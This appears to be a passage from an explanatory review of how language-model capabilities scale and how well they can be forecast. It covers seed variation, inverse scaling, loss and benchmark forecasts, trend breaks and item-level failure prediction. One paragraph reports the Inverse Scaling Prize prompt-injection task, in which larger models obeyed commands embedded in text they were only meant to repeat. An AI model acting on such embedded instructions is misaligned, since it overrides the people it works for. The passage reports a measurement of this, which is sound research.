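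This is good evidence that the flat stretch is not just an effect of all-or-nothing marking. The threshold is of limited use to forecasters, though, because Du and colleagues found it by looking at models on both sides of it. The figure of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how text is split into tokens. Once models passed the threshold, their scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

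A task's overall score can stay flat as models grow because opposite trends within the task cancel out. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions within each task by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. On one hard MMLU question, about where heat *doesn't* flow from, small models overlooked the negation and gave a high probability to a wrong choice.

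### The same recipe with different seeds

The random seed determines a model's starting parameter values and, usually, the order of its training text. Because training is expensive, most scaling curves show only one run at each model size, so a reader cannot tell how much of a jump was due to the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each model size, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer sums and one that did well. On a counting task with 250 seeds, performance plotted against model size showed a sudden jump for one seed and an almost straight line for another. Using the same seed at every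 size does not solve the problem, because the starting values it produces in a small model are not meaningfully related to those in a large one.

Two clusters explain how a smooth mean can coexist with jumps in single runs. Let q be the probability that a run succeeds, h the average score of successful runs and l the average score of failed runs. Then

mean score = q·h + (1 − q)·l

Suppose each training run scores either about 90% or about 10% on a task, and the chance of the high score rises with model size from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The mean score then rises in equal steps, from 18% to 34%, 50%, 66% and 82%. But anyone who trains one model per size will see a jump at whichever size first gets the high score, and possibly a fall at the next. When the chance of the high score is 50%, a forecast of 50% matches the mean but misses every run by about 40 points. Even the average of ten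 runs would have a standard error of about 13 points.

The addition experiment followed this pattern. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually. A cluster of highly successful runs did appear suddenly, but only once the models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer, and well before most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. So even if a task has a real threshold, someone who does only one run per size may misplace it.

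They then looked for clusters in real language models. Pretraining many models would have taken too much compute, so they started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored close to 0% because they did not produce answers in the required format. With 10%, some copies were still near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. With over 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. For a model three times as large, all copies reached that level with 10% MMLU questions.

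Since guessing earns 25%, the clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to give a valid answer, rather than in how much it knew. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create them. The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. A forecaster could have predicted any copy's training loss well without knowing whether that copy would score well on MMLU.

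The mean is smooth only if q changes gradually. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammar rules. Their training data also included other sentences, some of which favoured the correct rule. When these made up 10% of the mixture, the mean score over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80%, although some runs still scored 0%.

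### Finding the right tokens to attend to

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of the seed on task success to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens. A head's attention pattern is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens.

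Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One prompt contained a sequence ending in 9 and then the start of the same sequence again, so the right next token was 9. They counted a model as having learned the task if 9 was its most probable next token at the end of training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes had learned it, but some smaller models had not. The models learned it at different times, with larger ones earlier on average. In a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

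At the same moment, some heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. One head attended to the previous token, for example, and another to the token to be copied. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention weights from just after the jump and inserted them into the model from just before it. The weights from only 16 heads recovered most of the gain. They had picked these heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the test shows that the patterns were sufficient for that prompt but is weaker evidence about similar prompts.

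An artificial task gave more direct evidence. The input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on three of them. The loss fell in sudden steps as the model found the relevant bits for one output after another, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers directed the model's attention to the correct bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Models with more heads also learned better, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. If so, the probability of success could rise gradually with model size even though each success is abrupt. However, all the language models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

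Larger models are expensive to train, so researchers rarely run more than a few seeds, and how much the results vary between seeds depends on the benchmark. *PolyPythias* (2025), which also compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model had fairly stable perplexity, but accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order. With three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The training method under study raised each average by almost the same amount, but its effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

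Seeds also matter when developers fine-tune a finished model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the logic scores were 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0. The weak run left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so much of the gap may again come from formatting. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. The estimated standard deviation of the average score is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

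### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models perform worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes its 99 submissions and 11 winners. The organisers tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not have tailored their examples to.

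On some winning tasks, models tended to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions. One task, Memo Trap, asked for a version of the saying "absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". On another task, larger models repeated a common human mistake in logic. A third task added "not" to ordinary questions, such as what a beagle is *not* a type of. Small models answered at random, while many larger ones chose "dog" and did worse than chance. The examples in the prompt could also mislead models, as when every bet that was a good idea also happened to pay off.

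A better model of human text should assign a high probability to "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". On these tasks, the learning that lowers the loss also makes the wrong answer more likely, much as in the two-choice example above.

Not all of these trends continued in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six they fell and then recovered, making a U-shape, and on one they rose throughout. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that each task contains an easier distractor task. Small models would be unable to do either, medium-sized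 models would do the distractor, and large models would ignore it and do the real task.

The prompt also affected the trends. With one worked example in the prompt, the trends on the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance on four tasks improved steadily with model size, and PaLM models of every size solved almost all the logic problems. GPT-4 also had a nearly perfect score on the logic task, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

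Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In the contest's prompt injection task, a model had to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then declined, apparently because larger models were better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. A forecast based on the smaller models would have predicted further improvement.

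Some reversals may come from variation between runs. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, the mean score fell and then rose as the models became wider. The score fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Later reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, do better on the old contest tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy on those tasks or left it unchanged, but the paper also introduced new tasks on which longer reasoning made answers worse.

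Inverse scaling also occurs outside specially designed tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied 375 cases in which a larger open-weight model for images and text did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger one correctly answered 43.5% of the questions it had previously got wrong. It did better than the smaller model in 101 of the cases but still did worse in 96.

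## How accurate have forecasts of averages and of single tasks been?

Larger models do better on most tasks, so forecasts could often be accurate despite the reversals and unlucky seeds described above. The first accurate forecasts were of broad averages. Forecasts of single tasks have been less accurate, and since 2024 several of the averages have also deviated from their earlier trends.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

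The best-known early success appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the curve

L(C) = a·C^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way. Here C is training compute, b is a negative number and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On the published graph, the final loss lies almost exactly on the curve, but OpenAI gave no figure for the error.

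OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate on each problem, rather than the share of problems solved. This average followed an approximate power law in compute, and it depends heavily on the problems that a model rarely solves. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, while another solves the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Their average logarithms are the same, but their average success rates are 30% and 50%.

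OpenAI could only use problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, because zero has no logarithm. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published graph. OpenAI reported that it was almost as good for the other groups except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected. A new ability would have been most visible on the 15 omitted problems. OpenAI also noted that success on a single problem sometimes falls as models grow, and that GPT-4 did well on the betting task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, although earlier models had got worse at it with size.

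### Seventeen tasks, together and one at a time

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) published all their forecast errors in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). They trained many of the models on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute. Developers often do this because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one.

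For the loss, they used

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where M is the number of training tokens per parameter and E is the floor. For any fixed M, this is a power law in compute with the same exponent, so extra text per parameter shifts the curve without changing its slope on logarithmic axes. Using five small models, Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion. Both forecasts were off by 0.7%.

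They then related loss to the average share of wrong answers on 17 tasks, using the curve

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. This fit also included a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true error rates.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
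| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If a model got 30% of questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would be off by 24 percentage points. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, counts twice among the 17 tasks, yet the forecast of the average was accurate. Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to the average itself, so the quirks of single tasks could cancel out before the fit.

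The 0.05% error makes the method look more precise than it is. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the error in the 17-task average was 3.6%. Removing the largest model from the second fit raised the 0.05% error to 10.64%, because the shift meant extrapolating over a factor of more than 200 in compute instead of about 20. Loss forecasts were still accurate over that wider range, but forecasts of the benchmark average were not.

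The choice of tasks probably also helped. Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. This removed tasks on which small models' scores had not yet risen, and those are the scores most likely to rise suddenly at larger scale. They report that including such tasks does not invalidate the results. Even the loss was not predictable on every kind of text. For models trained on C4, which is mostly English, forecasts of the loss on program code were often far off, but forecasts for German were good.

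*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) found a similar gap using models from many developers. Extrapolations across a tenfold increase in compute had an average absolute error of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The models differed in architecture and training data as well as size, so a 6-point error for the aggregate is not surprising.

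### From compute to task loss to accuracy

To predict the score on a single task, a forecaster can measure loss on that task instead of on general text. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* for two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. The ladder used 3.2% of the compute needed to train the smaller OLMo 2 model and 1.3% of that needed for the larger one, or just under 1% of the two combined.

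The first step predicts the task loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Apart from the sign and the division by length, this is the quantity with which Schaeffer and colleagues began their chain of calculations. Bhagia and colleagues fitted

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each task.

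The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The curve is flat near the score for guessing at high loss and levels off near 100% at low loss. The fit used about 1,400 points from snapshots of the ladder models saved during training, plus an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy.

The effect of an error in the first step depends on where the model lies on this curve. Consider an invented four-choice task with a = −0.75, b = 1, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.8, so that accuracy ranges from 25% to 100%. If the true loss is 0.80 and the forecast is 5% too high, predicted accuracy drops from 62.5% to 56.6%. If the true loss is 1.40, the same relative error lowers predicted accuracy by only 0.3 points.

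The actual forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model had these relative errors:

| Task | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% |

On the first four tasks, predicted accuracy was within 2 percentage points for both target models. Over all eight, the absolute error averaged 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger, so the errors on the other four must have averaged roughly 7 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, without the intermediate loss, the average error was more than 30 points.

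The most accurate intermediate measure differed between tasks. On ARC-Challenge, using the loss on general web text reduced the error for the smaller model from 16.9% to 1.4%. On MMLU, the same change raised the error for the larger model from 0.7% to 5.0%. A task loss that also accounted for the wrong answers did better on ARC-Easy but raised the MMLU error to about 20%, so including wrong answers does not always improve a forecast, even though they help determine accuracy. These comparisons required the finished target models, which a forecaster working in advance would not have had.

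Bhagia and colleagues tested whether fluctuations in task loss over the last ten snapshots of their largest ladder model could give an earlier warning of forecast errors. Across ten tasks, including two they had dropped from the main study as too noisy, these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with errors in the second step. Most of this correlation comes from Winogrande, one of the two dropped tasks, which had the largest fluctuations and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33. BoolQ, the other dropped task, was also noisy, but its final accuracy forecast was off by only 1.8%. The size of the fluctuations may identify a very unreliable task, but it is weak evidence about the others.

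The ladder also depended on an easy question format. The software compared the probabilities of the full answers, which gives useful scores even for small models. If a model has to pick the letter of the right answer from a list, it needs several billion parameters to do better than chance, so small models provide little to extrapolate from. Bhagia and colleagues also used the ladder to predict the results of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took more than 200 times as much compute as the ladder. The errors were larger, but they still tended to be smaller on tasks with less noise.

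### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

Researchers often choose to forecast tasks that already show a signal in small models, so their success rates may not apply to tasks in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in the data from Gadre and colleagues and judged only 18 (39%) to have predictable scaling. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly (a "breakthrough").

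Lourie and colleagues called a task predictable if performance lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Typically, this means

y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the loss or perplexity on a chosen validation text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. This definition lowers the share in two ways. It excludes breakthrough tasks, whose scores follow an S-curve, although Bhagia and colleagues used S-curves with some success. The 46 tasks also include the 29 that Gadre and colleagues had left out of their average because small models scored too close to chance.

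Excluding S-curves makes sense when every small model is still on the flat part, because many different S-curves then fit the data equally well and forecasters cannot tell when the rise will begin. S-curves become useful once some of the models have begun to improve. A forecaster who accepted them in those cases would count more than 39% of tasks as predictable, but still not the tasks that reverse, fluctuate or show no trend. However, a good fit to existing models is a weaker test than an accurate forecast of a new one. The 39% is how often one family of curves fits one collection of tasks and models, not the probability that a forecast will succeed.

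Their second finding is that the relationship between loss and score depends on the text used to measure the loss. When the loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models were ahead when the loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models were ahead when it was measured on code. On each test, the models and their scores stayed the same, and only the loss values changed.

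A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code, while C4 consists of web pages. A model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code, so it will tend to score higher on a task about everyday English. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between training datasets, but less so for anyone predicting how a larger model trained on the same dataset will perform, because every model in that forecast has the same bias.

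Changes in the test can also alter a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared how ten tasks scaled in the models from Gadre and colleagues and in a later set, and three scaled differently. Results on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first set, where Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the later set, but those models covered a narrower range of losses. A wider range would probably have revealed one.

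### Learning the curve from other models

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026), the same three researchers and two colleagues then tried a method that does not assume a particular curve. They trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast how a language model's accuracy changes during training. The network receives the model's scores so far, the amounts of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. These probabilities preserve differences that averaging the loss removes.

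Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu, a model that forecasts task accuracy, on 144 open training runs covering six model sizes up to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. They then tested it on new seeds, a dataset not used in its training, and other models with up to 12 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks. Logistic curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though they were given the true future loss at each stage, which a forecaster would normally have to predict.

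Most of the 66 tasks appear to be subjects within one benchmark, MMLU. The published results list nine other benchmarks and MMLU, which has 57 subjects. If each subject counts as a task, the weighted average of the listed errors is 1.99, matching the headline figure. MMLU therefore seems to determine most of the result. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.02 points, compared with 3.57 for the logistic curves and 3.87 for always guessing the average score in the training data.

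Hu and colleagues also tested a version that used only the earlier scores, without token probabilities. By the same weighting, its error comes to about 2.11 points. Most of the gain over logistic curves therefore came from the earlier scores, which the logistic curves did not use. Token probabilities helped more on some individual benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, where they reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.51 points. On BoolQ, the error was still more than 5 points.

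NeuNeu's stated uncertainty was fairly accurate: its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the later scores. It also correctly predicted which of two competing training set-ups would do better in 76.6% of cases, about 13 points better than the logistic curves. But it can only make a forecast after the first fifth of the target run, which is already a large commitment for a very expensive model. A ladder can provide a forecast before the large run starts, so NeuNeu's error of 1.99 points is not directly comparable with the ladder's average error of 4 points.

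### The best attainable score

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast the best score that developers are likely to get from a given amount of compute, rather than the score of one model. They used results from about 5,000 existing open-weight models and more than 2,000 others that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that should lie above 98% of the models with a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, they estimated attainable scores of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

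They fitted the curve to models from one period of three months or more and tested it on models from the next period, up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hard mathematics benchmark, the curve kept moving up, so more new models than expected scored above the old one. The same happened to a lesser extent on the instruction-following test.

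An error of 2 points is large when only 2% of models are expected to exceed the boundary, because it can mean that 4% did. The error would also be 2 points if no models exceeded the boundary, however much too high the curve was. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that penalises distance from the boundary. On new models, its value was about 21% lower for the S-curve than for a flat boundary that ignored compute. The average error in the share of models below the boundary was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for the flat boundary. Accounting for compute clearly improved the forecasts, but these main tests only covered amounts of compute that already appeared in the earlier data, so they tested forecasts for later models rather than larger ones.

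### Laws in compute and trends over time

The moving boundary in mathematics shows why a law that predicts results from compute needs to be tested separately from a trend over calendar time. The trend also reflects changes in spending, data and methods.

For the GPT-4 type of law, the speed at which loss falls over time is

|b| · (L − c) · g

where g is the growth rate of the logarithm of compute. If g is constant, the loss falls more and more slowly as it approaches the floor, c. A sudden speed-up under the same law requires g to rise.

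g would have to rise at least sevenfold to produce the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's loss data. If compute had been tripling every year, it would have to grow by a factor of about 2,200 a year (3⁷). If it had been growing by only 40% a year, a factor of about 10.5 would be enough (1.4⁷). A sevenfold acceleration could therefore be fairly ordinary if compute had been growing slowly, but very implausible if it had been growing quickly.

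The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and the fitted line bends in February 2026. The graph plots loss against release date, not training compute, so it shows a break in a trend over calendar time. It cannot show whether a law relating loss to compute also broke, and the models did not all share one recipe. The failure of the later trend is therefore compatible with the success of the GPT-4 forecast, even though both concern loss on OpenAI's own code.

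gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation for the bend. According to this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, and the delayed research and unused computing power took effect within a few months. On this view, the slow period was the unusual one. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that other explanations should have to beat it. It would also mean that the new slope is a poor guide to later years, because a company can only catch up once.

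Better training recipes can shift a compute scaling law even when nobody makes a mistake. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found that better data helped as much as using 12 times as much compute, and better model designs as much as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a forecast based on the 2019 recipe would underestimate a 2025 model's effective compute by a factor of about 44. However, Patel and Han used small models and measured the gains on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss.

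Pachocki proposes loss as a common measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt shared limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A law that predicts loss from compute could help a developer judge whether a planned training run would cross a limit. Predicting when the industry will reach that limit requires a forecast over calendar time, which is much less reliable.

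### Breaks in benchmark trends

Trends in averages of benchmark scores have also changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the slower trend would have been 8 points too low after one year.

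Progress did not accelerate on every measure. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fitted an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions. Whether a broad index shows a break can therefore depend partly on which tests it contains.

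The leading score is also the highest score from any developer, so it can hide differences between developers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. OpenAI's faster progress had already changed the industry-wide line by then, so that line alone would not show that the two companies sped up at different times.

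Loss can depart from its trend while benchmark indexes stay on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers are trying to explain why this happened with OpenAI's loss and two capability indexes, including the ECI. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss would miss this difference because it measures the prediction of one token at a time.

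Trends that speed up make earlier forecasts too low, but forecasts based on aggregates can also be far too high for practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Estimates derived from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap comes from comparing benchmark problems with messier research tasks, rather than from extrapolation. Even so, someone who used the ECI to plan real projects would have expected AI to handle much longer tasks than it could.

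## Can it be known in advance which items a model will fail?

An accurate forecast of a model's average score doesn't identify which answers will be wrong. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark, a user can expect it to fail about one similar item in ten. Without further information, every item carries the same 10% risk, so the user doesn't know which answers to check. A second predictor, which researchers often call an assessor, estimates how likely the model is to succeed on each item before the model answers. Item-level predictability is the extent to which these estimates can improve on assigning every item the same risk.

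### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

In this invented example, two models each answer 900 of 1,000 items correctly. An assessor for each model sorts the items into 800 that look safe and 200 that look risky.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the 800 "safe" items | 99% | 91% |
| Success rate on the 200 "risky" items | 54% | 86% |
| Accuracy on all items | 90% | 90% |
| Share of items usable with at most 5% errors | 80% | 0% |
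| Share of items usable with at most 10% errors | 100% | 100% |

A user who can accept 5% errors could rely on model A for 80% of the items and give the rest to a person. The same user could not rely on model B at all, because it fails 9% of even the items that look safe. Model B's failures may be harder to foresee, or its assessor may be worse, since the usable share depends on both the model and its assessor.

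*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses this share to rank pairs of models and assessors. Ranking pairs only by how well the assessor predicts would put a model that always fails first, because its failures are perfectly predictable. Under the share, a less accurate model can still rank higher. In the paper's illustration, a system with 50% accuracy ranks above one with 66% when users tolerate few errors, because its assessor separates successes from failures much better.

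Most studies report a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the assessor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item the model gets right than to a randomly chosen item it gets wrong. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An assessor that uses only the model's average accuracy also has an AUROC of 0.5, since it gives every item the same score. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether, for example, the model succeeds on 80% of the items to which the assessor gives an 80% chance.

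An AUROC that sounds high may be of little practical use. Suppose a model is 75% accurate and the assessor's scores for right and wrong items form two bell curves of equal width. If a user tolerates errors in 5% of the answers they accept, they can accept only about 3% of items at an AUROC of 0.70, about 12% at 0.75, and about 39% at 0.84.

### Predicting from the text of the question

The simplest assessors take only the question as input. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 for each of 41 language models, combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three standard classifiers. The training data were the models' results on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

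On other MMLU-Pro questions, most of the 492 pairs had an AUROC close to chance, and the best reached about 0.7. Some pairs had a large usable share at a 20% error limit, but that limit was lenient because the most accurate model already got 75% of all questions right. The usable share fell sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which they had not seen in training. The best pairs also differed from those on MMLU-Pro, so good results on one benchmark are a poor basis for choosing an assessor for another.

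### Predicting from the model's internal state

Researchers can also record an open-weight model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues did this in *No Answer Needed* (2025) for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. This kind of simple predictor is called a linear probe.

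A text-based assessor did slightly better than the probe on other trivia questions, but the probe was clearly better on new kinds of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.18 higher than the best alternative's when the models had to name a city's country, and 0.10 to 0.22 higher when they had to give the birth years of notable people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the text-based assessors had picked up accidental features of trivia questions that do not carry over to other datasets. The probe did well with only 160 training questions, and it did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of more than 48,000.

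However, no method worked on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, possibly because a model either can or cannot recall a fact by the time it has read the question, while success on a longer problem also depends on steps it has yet to write.

Probes trained on mathematics problems do better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.8 for two models specialised in mathematics. But when the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems and its remaining failures became harder to predict. In the table, the model's answer is the most common one across five attempts.

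| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The more useful setting depends on how many errors the user accepts. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, and with the linear probe, about 55% of items are usable at low effort and 47% at high effort if the error limit is 5%. If the limit is 10%, about 90% are usable at low effort and all are usable at high effort, where the error rate is below 10% even without screening. The non-linear probe recovered much of the loss at high effort but not at medium effort, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the model rather than the choice of probe.

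Human difficulty is also a limited guide to which items models will fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty other researchers had estimated from students' results. Probes on the models' activations predicted this human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, the probes' estimates of model difficulty predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did at every level of effort, and human and model difficulty differed more as the model reasoned for longer.

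For programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt will pass the tests, compared with 0.66 for a predictor using only prompt length. Length is a weak baseline, though: when Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether a small coding model would solve a problem in five attempts, length scored 0.64, a simple method based on which words appear in the question scored 0.86, and their probe scored 0.91. Much of what a probe detects in coding problems may therefore be visible in the text.

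### Rating what each item demands

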